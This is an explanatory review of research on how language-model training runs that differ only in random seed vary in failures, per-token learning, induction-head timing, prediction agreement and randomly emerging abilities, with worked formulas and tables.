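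A hidden Markov model fitted to training runs at one model size can work at another. Those fitted to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million weights identified the failures and explained 96 or 97% of the variance when applied to the 410-million-weight checkpoints. The one fitted to the 14-million-weight runs explained only 18%.

The aim was to stop bad runs early and save computation, but the prediction became reliable only with about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run. Although the failed runs' early departure from the normal course is visible in hindsight, the eight healthy runs differ so much in timing that an early move into state 2 is probably not distinctive enough to justify stopping a run. A better detector would also be hard to validate with only two failed runs.

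The failures may be specific to the Pythia recipe at this size, so they don't show that larger models are generally less stable. The ten Llama-2-7B runs of Madaan and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which makes it unlikely that any of them collapsed.

### When runs learn single tokens

Average scores over a test or corpus can agree even if the runs learn different things at different times, so following the loss on individual tokens is a finer check. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five 124-million-weight GPT-2 models with different starting weights and data orders. At 222 checkpoints per run, they recorded the surprisal of each of one million tokens of unseen text. Surprisal is −log₂ P(token), the usual loss measured in bits. They then fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal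 over training.

Loss on a single token is much less smooth than the overall loss. It often drops suddenly, and sometimes it rises again, which is called forgetting. For example, in a text about an app-building tool named "fastlane", the model must predict "lane" after "fast". The loss on this token rose and fell substantially during training, with similar peaks and dips in all five runs. For the median token, the loss curve in one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves.

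Tokens differ enormously in difficulty, so the final level of a curve already goes a long way towards identifying it. The correlations for separate features of the curve are more informative about timing:

| Feature of a token's learning curve | Correlation between runs | Variance that simple text features explain |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.98 | 61% |
| Step at which the model learns the token | 0.84 | 78% |
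| Total forgetting | 0.79 | 27% |
| Fluctuation late in training | 0.65 | 32% |

A model is counted as having learned a token at the step where the curve gets halfway from chance to its lowest point, with steps on a logarithmic scale. The token's frequency alone explains 76% of the variance in this step. Forgetting depends more on the immediate context, and tokens that are improbable given the previous four are more likely to be forgotten. One reason is that a model's predictions first resemble plain word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. A token that is common in general but unlikely after the preceding words can therefore become harder to predict as the model moves on to pairs. Some such tokens recover later, presumably because the model starts to use more of the context.

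Michaelov and colleagues found these phases in the same order in PolyPythias, the Stanford GPT-2 models and their own Parc runs, and the intervals between seeds were almost too narrow to see on the plots. The visible exceptions were small differences in the first ten steps of the Pythia models and one aberrant checkpoint, at step 256,000 of a GPT-2 run. Each plotted point is a correlation over about 78,000 words, so it shows the overall trend but little about any particular word.

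Chang and colleagues also asked which tokens the runs disagree about. They measured the average distance between the five curves for each token and tried to predict it:

- **Token frequency** explains 19.5% of the variance. Runs agree more on common tokens.
- **Probability given the previous four tokens** adds 4.2 points. Runs agree more on predictable tokens.
- **Part of speech and position within the word** add 2.6 points. Runs agree most on words that form a single token, and less on the later pieces of words that the software has split.
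- **Length, frequency and diversity of context** together add under 2 points. Longer contexts go with slightly more disagreement.

All of these together explain 28%. The rest is partly systematic, because the tokens that vary a lot in one set of three runs tend to vary in another (correlation 0.80, though any two sets of three from five runs share at least one run). So some tokens are reliably unstable for reasons that simple statistics don't capture.

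Chang and colleagues infer from the repeated jumps that the model must reach a certain state, perhaps by learning something else, before it can learn the token. Each of the five runs saw the text in a different order, so no particular batch can have triggered a jump that happens at the same point in all of them. The mix of text also stayed the same throughout. The different orders are a good argument against batches as the cause, but the timing could still depend on something outside the model that changes on a fixed schedule, such as the learning rate.

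The same token-level view explains why the total loss is such a poor guide to developmental events. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, describe the loss on token i with an S-shaped curve:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ ℓᵢ(after) + Δᵢ × [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), τᵢ is the step at the middle of the drop, λᵢ is its steepness and Δᵢ is its size. In a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 300 billion tokens, the sum of these drops reproduced the smooth curve of the total loss. The total depends mostly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage, so two runs that learned different tokens at the same rate would have nearly the same loss curve. The paper shows examples from three seeds in which the loss on the same token drops at a similar time in each run, but it gives no measure of agreement over all tokens.

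*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss on single examples by direction of change in the weights and finds separate breakthroughs that cancel or blur in the example's total loss. Two runs with matching loss curves for a token could therefore still have learned different things, although that match is stronger evidence of similar learning than a match in average loss.

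### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads have the best-tested timing of any internal part. Aoyama and colleagues trained models under many combinations of batch size B (sequences per step) and context size C (tokens per sequence), added six Pythia models, and fitted a formula for the onset step:

onset step ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size makes the onset about 23% earlier in steps, and doubling the context size makes it about 35% earlier. The number of weights, from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference. Measured in tokens instead of steps, larger batches delay the onset because each step uses more tokens.

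The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets in tokens. Part of that correlation arises because converting steps to tokens multiplies both values by B × C. In a fairer test, which measured onsets in steps on held-out recipes, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

For a Pythia model, trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset near step 400, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. This is earlier than the token counts that Olsson and colleagues reported, probably in part because Aoyama and colleagues date the first bend in the attention score. For the Parc runs, the formula gives an onset at about step 810 of 4,000, so those runs may well be long enough for induction heads to form after all.

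Aoyama and colleagues repeated six recipes with three seeds. Their paper labels the onsets for these recipes as numbers of updates, but the values run from 2.9 to 4.3, which only makes sense if they are base-10 logarithms. The table below gives the onsets in steps. Its last two columns come from the recipe and the published checkpoint schedule.

| Batch size × context size | Average onset (steps) | Standard deviation across seeds | Onset (tokens) | Gap between checkpoints at that point (tokens) |
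|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | about 15% | 21M | 10M |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | about 16% | 28M | 10M |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | about 7% | 53M | 10M |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | about 2% | 94M | 10M |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | about 5% | 127M | 100M |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | about 8% | 426M | 100M |

The seeds agree well, but in every recipe the spread between them is smaller than the gap between neighboring checkpoints. The onset is estimated from straight lines fitted through those checkpoints, so the exact step is partly interpolated, and the checkpoints are too far apart to support a spread as precise as 2%. The recipe clearly matters far more than the seed, since average onsets differ by a factor of 25 between recipes.

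### Could the schedule align the runs?

All runs of a recipe follow the same learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate helps determine when an event happens, the shared schedule partly explains why runs agree on timing. All ten 160-million-weight Pythia models make their first state transition at step 2,000, about when the warm-up ends, which hints at such an effect. But the smaller models make theirs several thousand steps later, so the end of warm-up can't be the whole cause.

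Few studies test this directly. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) examines a model that generates text by repairing corrupted tokens. Such models learn which tokens are possible in a context before they learn which are most common. Adding a 384-step warm-up delayed the first kind of learning more than the second, so the two came much closer together, but their order stayed the same. This was a single run, so we can't compare the effect with the variation between seeds.

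Some evidence suggests that the learning rate schedule doesn't set the timing of these events. Aoyama and colleagues ended the warm-up after 10 million tokens in all their own models, yet the heads formed between 21 and 426 million tokens into training, so their onset doesn't simply follow the end of the warm-up. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first 10% of training, and their example tokens still dropped at similar times in all three runs, so a falling learning rate can't explain that agreement. To measure how much the schedule contributes elsewhere, researchers would need to train several seeds under each of several schedules and compare the spread in onset within and between schedules.

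## Do runs become more alike as they train?

Two runs can reach the same developmental stage at the same step and still predict different words. The predictions of different runs of a Pythia model are most alike within the first few hundred steps, when the runs have learned little except which words are common. They quickly become less alike once the runs start to use context, and after about step 2,000 the predictions of the larger models' runs slowly become more alike again. The answers these runs give to multiple-choice questions, however, agree no better at the end of training than at step 10,000.

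### Measuring the difference between two runs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full list of probabilities that each run gives to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that two runs assign in the same context, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when the two runs assign identical probabilities. If the next token were drawn from the first run's probabilities, the KL divergence would be the second run's extra loss per prediction, on average.

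Suppose only two tokens can follow "fast": "lane" and "food". Run A gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and run B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(A ‖ B) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915

Swapping the runs gives a slightly different number, about 0.105. Fehlauer and colleagues define their measure as an average over many contexts and random pairs of runs, with either run equally likely to come first. They reverse the sign and call the result convergence, so a higher number means more similar runs.

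Earlier studies, including that of Chang and colleagues, correlated the surprisals that two runs assign to the same tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues give two cases in which this correlation is misleading. In the first, two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly across tokens, so their predictions are nearly identical, but the correlation is near zero because the tiny deviations from evenness are random. In the second, two models both ignore context and rank tokens by how common they are, but one is far more confident than the other. Their surprisals are linearly related, so the correlation is near one even though their probabilities differ a lot.

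After the first steps, the two measures largely agree. The correlation between Chang and colleagues' runs stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000. It was highest almost exactly when the models' predictions matched plain word frequencies, dipped as they approached the statistics of five-token sequences, and then rose steadily to the end.

### Four phases

Fehlauer and colleagues applied their measure to five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, using five of the ten seeds and 4,662 tokens of unseen text from the Pile.

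Every run starts out giving nearly equal probability to every token, and for about the first 16 steps the learning rate is still so low that the predictions barely change. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs rapidly become much more alike because they all learn how common each token is. A model at this stage gives "the" a high probability whatever came before it.

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs quickly become less alike as they begin to use the preceding text, each in its own way. From about step 2,000 they slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models. The smallest models barely converge and finish training about as far apart as they began. The step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next in this analysis, so each boundary could be off by a factor of up to two.

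The runs stop moving apart near step 2,000, and Fehlauer and colleagues note that in-context learning improves at about the same time. They measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it can use 400 earlier tokens instead of 50. They suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. But the learning-rate warm-up also ends near step 2,000, and the learning rate falls from then on. Smaller updates cause less random movement in the weights, which could bring the runs together even if induction heads have no effect.

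Fehlauer and colleagues list the warm-up as a possible source of artifacts, but counter that the three smallest models share a learning-rate schedule and still differ in how much they converge. This shows that the schedule can't fully explain the differences between sizes, but it doesn't show what causes the turn at step 2,000.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. They trained separate models for each amount of data and let the learning rate decline fully in each, so they could compare finished models instead of mid-schedule checkpoints. Beyond about 25 bytes of text per weight, extra data hardly changed how much the runs disagreed. This hints that the falling learning rate contributed to the slow reconvergence in Pythia. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the largest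 of these models had 170 million weights and Fehlauer and colleagues also found little reconvergence in small models.

### How runs can move apart while both improve

While the Pythia runs diverge from one another, their loss keeps falling, so each run is still getting closer to the true distribution of text.

The "fast lane" example shows how runs can get closer to the truth while becoming less alike. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for "lane" and 0.3 for "food". Early in training, both runs give each token 0.5, so the divergence between them is zero and each has a divergence of 0.082 from the truth. Later, run A overestimates "lane" at 0.8 and run B underestimates it at 0.6. Their divergences from the truth have fallen to 0.028 and 0.022, but the divergence between them has risen to about 0.1.

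If runs err in opposite directions, averaging their predictions should cancel some of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this to measure disagreement. They average the log-probabilities that the runs give to each token, then rescale them so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. The gain in loss is exactly the average divergence from the pooled prediction to the individual runs:

average loss of the runs − loss of the pooled prediction = average KL(pool ‖ run)

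In the example, pooling gives "lane" a probability of 0.71 and removes 99% of the avoidable error. Real runs are very different from this example. The table below shows results on web text collected in August 2026, for three suites in which the runs differ by seed. Delphi is a recent open suite with three runs at each of eleven sizes. Losses are per byte, and the disagreement column corrects for the small number of runs. The last column divides the disagreement by the loss above 0.334, which is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor.

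| Suite | Weights | Runs | Average loss | Disagreement | Share of avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M | 6 | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8% |
| Pythia | 410M | 8 | 0.588 | 0.030 | 12% |
| DataDecide | 29M | 3 | 0.782 | 0.039 | 9% |
| DataDecide | 1.3B | 3 | 0.510 | 0.021 | 12% |
| Delphi | 447M | 3 | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Delphi | 9.7B | 3 | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14% |

Roughly 85% to 92% of the avoidable error is common to all runs of a recipe, and the rest depends on the seed. The exact shares depend on an uncertain estimate of the perfect predictor's loss. With the lowest value that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider, 0.260, the seed-dependent share for the largest Delphi model would be about 9% instead of 14%.

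Disagreement between runs shrinks slowly as models get larger. It is roughly proportional to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ lies between 0.14 and 0.20 in the suites with repeated seeds, so doubling the number of weights reduces disagreement by 9% to 13%. The runs mostly disagree about tokens that are hard to predict, and on those tokens disagreement shrinks more slowly with size. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so the Delphi trend combines the effects of size and data.

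Both studies' results depend on which runs they include. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds, including seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million weights, so four of their ten pairs at that size contain a failed run. Healthy runs at that size are probably more alike than their results suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped any Pythia run whose loss was more than 0.01 above the median for its size. This removed two runs at 410 million weights and four of the ten at 14 million, so their figures for the smallest models may understate the disagreement between runs.

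### Which words the runs disagree about

Runs agree well on common tokens and poorly on rare ones. In the analysis by Fehlauer and colleagues, runs stop diverging early on common tokens and stay in fairly high agreement. On rare tokens, they go through the full divergence and end up further apart than before training. This is less serious than it sounds, because untrained runs are alike only in giving every token roughly equal probability.

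Function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, converge more than nouns, verbs and adjectives. At 410 million weights, runs end training no more alike on nouns than they began, and in some cases less alike. Verbs converge more than nouns, and runs agree more on base forms and the past tense than on participles. Function words are also common, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression with frequency, part of speech and model size together. Frequency had almost no influence on agreement until about step 256, then clearly predicted it, which makes sense if the runs weren't yet using context before that.

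Among the individual tokens listed, the divergence is about 0.06 for "'t", the ending of words like "don't", and for "am", which nearly always follows "I". A typical token is near 0.41. The highest values are for fragments such as "LEY" (2.87) and "äll" (2.29), which probably come from unusual names or words.

These results come from 4,662 tokens of English text, which can contain only a few examples of any rare word, so the comparisons between narrow groups of words are less certain than the four phases. Two repeats support the general pattern. The first uses BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Fehlauer and colleagues calculated the probability that each run gives to the grammatical sentence relative to the other, and the divergence between runs went through broadly the same phases. The second uses the MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints start too late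 to show the early phases, but the runs again diverge and then slowly become more alike.

### Do the runs give the same answers?

Most users of a model care about which answer it gives, not about small changes in probability. Van der Wal and colleagues checked whether the PolyPythias runs choose the same options on multiple-choice tests. They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences that corrects for agreement by luck:

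κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two runs that guess at random among four options agree on about 25% of questions. If two trained runs agree on 62.5%, κ is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means the runs always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

The correction matters even more when models are accurate. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare which images classifiers and people get right or wrong. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa still depends partly on accuracy. If one system is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.29, however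 similar their errors. This is a minor problem for runs of one recipe, which usually have similar accuracy.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new run with the original Pythia model of the same size. On easy science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training.

The early peak probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same facts. Accuracy was only starting to rise, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answer to a given question by default. A model that has learned little beyond word frequencies might pick whichever option contains the most common words. Kappa can't correct for this because the favored option differs from question to question, so the agreement looks like shared knowledge.

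*Copying Before Suppression* shows a clear case of runs sharing a mistake. At their lowest point, its nine runs averaged 27.7% accuracy on the repeated-name test, where guessing would give 50%. Two runs with that accuracy must have made the same error on at least about 45% of the questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run with its own final version. Agreement reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then rose. So a run keeps changing over the last 130,000 steps, but its answers don't become more like those of other runs. The larger models' full probabilities do become more alike across runs over the same period. Both can happen because a small difference in probability is enough to change which option ranks first.

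How often runs with different seeds disagree on a question depends on the test. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) followed eight runs of a 410-million-weight model across ten checkpoints. Different seeds mostly got the same questions right on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but differed a lot on HellaSwag and PIQA. The designers of those two tests chose wrong options that sound nearly as plausible as the right one, so a slight change in probability can flip the answer. The stability on MMLU probably doesn't reflect knowledge, since even the seven-billion-weight models of Madaan and colleagues scored barely above chance in one of its formats.

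### Equal scores, different answers

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this kind of disagreement in older models. The researchers pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned each model five times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two medium-sized models that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on about 8% of the questions, although their accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. When the pretraining seeds also differed, the models disagreed on 10% to 11%. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

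These numbers are consistent because the differences mostly cancel out. On a test with 10,000 questions, two runs that disagree on 10% of them give different answers to 1,000 questions. If chance decides which run is right on each, their scores typically differ by around √1,000, or 32 questions, which is 0.3 percentage points.

Larger BERT models agreed only slightly more across pretraining seeds. Accuracy rose by 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, but disagreement between seeds fell only from 10.7% to 10.1%.

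Differences between runs of the same size make it hard to tell whether a larger model has become worse at a particular question. In a single comparison, the largest BERT was wrong and a medium-sized one right on 4.5% of questions, but much of that could be chance, because two medium-sized models disagree on about 8%. Zhong and colleagues therefore averaged the results of 50 models per size for each question and subtracted the changes that chance alone would produce. They concluded that the largest model was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the questions.

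Sellam and colleagues found similar disagreement among the MultiBERTs. On most tasks, two runs gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, and using different pretraining seeds lowered agreement by one or two points. The drop was larger on sentence pairs designed to defeat a common shortcut, where agreement fell from 88% with the same pretraining seed to 82% with different ones.

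## Why do some runs gain an ability that others never gain?

Two runs with the same average score can give different answers to many questions. On some tasks the differences are larger and the results are bimodal: some runs can do the task, others can't do it at all, and few fall in between. The best current explanation is that such abilities require certain attention heads to attend to a few particular tokens. The heads learn to do this suddenly, at a point in training that varies widely by chance. In larger models this usually happens earlier, so fewer runs finish training without the ability.

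### Two clusters of runs

The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks, where models can be small enough to train hundreds of times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum from last digit to first, the direction in which people carry, and extra symbols marked corresponding digits. Other models were trained to count from one number to another. For example, given 5 and 9, a model had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had at most 30 numbers and test sequences had up to 60. For each model size, the team trained 200 seeds on addition and 250 on counting.

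Below a minimum model size no seed helps, and in a range above it the seed matters a great deal. The smallest models never managed the longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when depth was varied, and at two attention heads per layer when width was varied. Above those sizes, runs of the same recipe split into a cluster that mostly failed and a cluster that did much better, and the successful cluster grew with model size. One-layer counting models, however wide, counted almost perfectly up to the training length but always failed at length 60.

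### A gradual change that looks sudden

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. They usually train one model per size, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs of some task score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the share s of successful runs rises with model size. The average score is then

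average = 90 × s + 5 × (1 − s)

| Share of successful runs | Average score | Most common score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 | 5 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 39 | 5 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 90 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 90 | 34 |

The average rises by 17 points at every size, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 between the second and third sizes. No single run scores near the average. A researcher who trained one run at each of the four sizes would see one clean jump about 54% of the time, and it could come at any of three places. About 39% of the time, the score would fall from 90 to 5 at least once as size increased. Even ten runs per size would leave the average uncertain by about 13 points in the middle of the range, so this kind of study needs hundreds of seeds.

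The addition results follow this pattern. The most common accuracy rose sharply at one size, but the average accuracy, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy among those runs all rose gradually, except at the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible. The team also plotted accuracy against size separately for each seed. Some curves jumped and others were nearly straight. A given seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

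On the counting task, the average accuracy of four-layer models first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The fall happened because a smaller share of runs succeeded (scored above 50%). Average accuracy among the successful runs rose steadily with width, which the overall average doesn't show.

### Restarting the top of a larger model

Pretraining 80 copies of a large model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the last attention layer and the output matrix, which turns the model's final vector into token probabilities, to random numbers. Then they trained all the weights further on mixes of news articles and MMLU exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mix.

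When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model had no failures at 10%, but its runs formed similar clusters at lower shares of MMLU.

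Retraining 80 copies of one model is a weak substitute for 80 pretraining runs. The copies inherit nearly all their weights from a single pretraining run, so differences that arise early in training can't appear. Yang and Park's fine-tuning experiments suggest that those early differences often matter more than later ones. The copies are also relearning something the original model could already do, and their lower layers still hold most of the necessary knowledge. The clusters differ mainly in whether their runs recover the answer format.

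The further training was also short, with two passes through the data for the smaller model and five for the larger. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time, and the comparison between the two sizes is partly a comparison of training lengths. The number of runs for the larger model is unclear, because the main text gives 80 seeds per mix and an appendix gives 20. If 10% of runs fail, a set of 20 will include no failures about one time in eight. The experiment shows that chance can produce two clusters in a model of half a billion weights, but not how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

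### Could the scoring create the clusters?

Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability are an illusion produced by all-or-nothing scoring. The same objection applies when runs seem to cluster into those that have an ability and those that lack it. A 40-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets only 1.5% of the sums right. At 99.5% per digit, it gets 82% right. Runs with modestly different per-digit accuracy could therefore have very different scores on whole sums.

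To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score that changes smoothly. For each test sum they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged over the sums:

error = (1/number of sums) × Σ (highest token loss in the sum)

The researchers used the highest loss because errors are rare, and averaging over all tokens would hide them. The addition runs still fell into clusters. The failed runs in the counting task were more spread out but still formed a visible bump.

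For the Qwen runs, the team applied Hartigan's dip test to the ordinary loss on the MMLU answers. The test starts from a curve showing the share of runs at or below each value. If the results cluster around one value, the curve steepens up to that value and then flattens. Two clusters give a steep stretch, a flat stretch and another steep stretch, a shape that no single-peaked distribution has. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve for a single-peaked distribution. It is close to zero for one large cluster and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when half the runs have one value and half another. The p-value is the chance of a dip at least this large in a sample of the same size from an evenly spread distribution.

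For the smaller Qwen model at the 10% mix, a single peak fits the losses poorly (p < 0.001), though the test doesn't determine how many clusters there are. Measuring loss also revealed clusters among low-scoring runs that looked identical by accuracy. The overall training loss of 80 seeds, by contrast, formed one smooth peak.

The scoring alone probably doesn't explain the clusters, because they appear in several scores and several tasks but not in the training loss. A smooth score doesn't fully rule out that explanation, though, because a smooth function can still be steep enough to split a broad spread of runs into two groups.

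### When the Pythia runs learn to repeat a string

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked when during training an ability appears, using all ten PolyPythias runs at each of the five sizes. Each of their tests is a single prompt with one right next token:

| Task | What the model must do | Result across the runs |
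|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Finish the second copy of a string | Some small runs never do it; all ten runs at 160M and 410M do |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion", as earlier in the text | Appears early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next entry of a numbered list | Larger models learn it sooner |
| Indirect object | Recall that John gives something to Mary, not to John | Missing from most runs of about 124M |

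A run has the ability if the right token is its most probable prediction at the final checkpoint. For runs that pass, the team uses binary search to look for the first checkpoint that also predicts the right token. The search tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. The onset is the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so a run that fails at step 11,000 and succeeds at step 12,000 has an onset of 11,500.

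On the repetition prompt, runs of the same model size learned the answer at widely different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and more of their runs learned it at all. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the probability of the right token stays very low for a long time and then rises to about 0.6 between two neighboring checkpoints. Because probability is a smooth measure, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the sudden rise. The rise looks instantaneous but could have taken most of the 1,000 steps between checkpoints.

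Binary search works only if a run keeps the right answer once it has learned it. Baherwani and colleagues report that their runs do. However, their definition counts a run that learned the answer and lost it before the end as never having learned it. The small Pythia models lose accuracy on several benchmarks late in training, so some runs that appear never to have learned the answer could have learned it and then lost it.

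"Never" may also mean "not yet". Suppose, as a simplification, that a run has the same small chance of finding the answer at every step. The share of runs that have found it by the end of training is then

share = 1 − e^(−T/m)

where T is the length of training and m is the average wait. A share of 20% corresponds to an average wait of 4.5 times the length of training, and a share of 80% to 0.62 times. A sevenfold reduction in the average wait would therefore turn an ability that most runs lack into one that most runs have. This fits the finding that larger models are both faster and more reliable.

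Longer training might not help runs that fail to generalise on the addition task. Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they had learned the training data, which contained no 40-digit numbers. A run that adds 35-digit numbers perfectly but fails at 40 digits therefore has little training loss left to push it towards the more general method. The Pythia training text, by contrast, does contain repeated strings, so a model that can't continue them has a higher training loss.

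### How much rests on one prompt?

A single prompt is a narrow test of an ability. In the repetition task, the prompt ends in 8 and the correct next token is 9, which ordinary counting would also give. More importantly, Baherwani and colleagues found that even within one run, an ability can appear at different points in training for different prompts of the same task. They chose single prompts because this variation made it harder to identify the responsible heads and to compare model sizes.

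The variation matters for the claim that larger models are reliable. All ten runs of the 410-million-weight model solved the main repetition prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a larger set of similar prompts. Even on the main prompt, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

So the study identifies when a run gets one particular prompt right. That is a real developmental event, but the run may learn to repeat strings in general at a different time. The authors suspect that a model may learn how to copy at one time and learn when to copy at other times, separately for each kind of context.

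### Bringing an ability forward by one checkpoint

The sudden rise in probability coincides with a change in attention. In the repetition task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied. To test whether such changes cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted them into an earlier checkpoint of the same run:

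1. Take the first checkpoint that solves the prompt and the one just before it.
2. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record each head's attention weights.
3. Run it through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use its later attention weights. The information that the head carries still comes from the earlier checkpoint.
4. Record how much the probability of the right token rises, and repeat for every head.
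5. Set aside heads that merely attend more to the first token of the text, a common habit that has little to do with the task. Then force the 16 most effective of the remaining heads together.

Patching these heads brought the earlier checkpoint's probability for the right token close to the later checkpoint's. Patching fewer heads had less effect, so the ability doesn't depend on one head alone. The earlier checkpoint evidently had the rest of the mechanism almost ready and mainly lacked attention to the right positions.

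The experiment makes the ability appear one checkpoint earlier, but it can't show that the same patch would work 20,000 steps earlier. The 16 heads are also the ones that helped most on this same prompt, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. As a check, the team compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in the seven 410-million-weight runs that solved them all. Any two sets of 16 shared between 2 and 10 heads. The average overlap was nearly five times what chance would give, but in one run it was barely above chance.

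Patching also can't explain why a particular run never learns the task, because such a run has no later attention pattern to patch in. To study these failures, the team used tasks where the right pattern is known in advance.

### Learning the parts in a different order

In the first of these tasks, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three positions for each output bit stay the same throughout training, and the model has to discover them from 560 possible sets. Knowing two of the positions doesn't help, because the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 until the third is known. This makes the task hard to learn through small improvements.

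The total loss fell in steps. Each drop came when the model found the positions for one output bit, and in the example that Baherwani and colleagues show, two heads focused on those positions at the same moment. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the team added a bias that pushed every head towards the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. This is good evidence that finding the positions is the slow part and computing the parity is easy.

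The second task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbors. The model had to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. Longer rows lengthened the initial plateau, when the loss barely moves. With 512 cells per row, no model without the attention bias made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length.

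Models with more attention heads reached a lower loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning the right pattern, so adding heads makes success more likely. That would explain why large models learn earlier and more reliably. But greater size doesn't always help. On the parity task, models with 8 or 12 layers learned nothing useful in 10,000 steps, although a single layer was enough.

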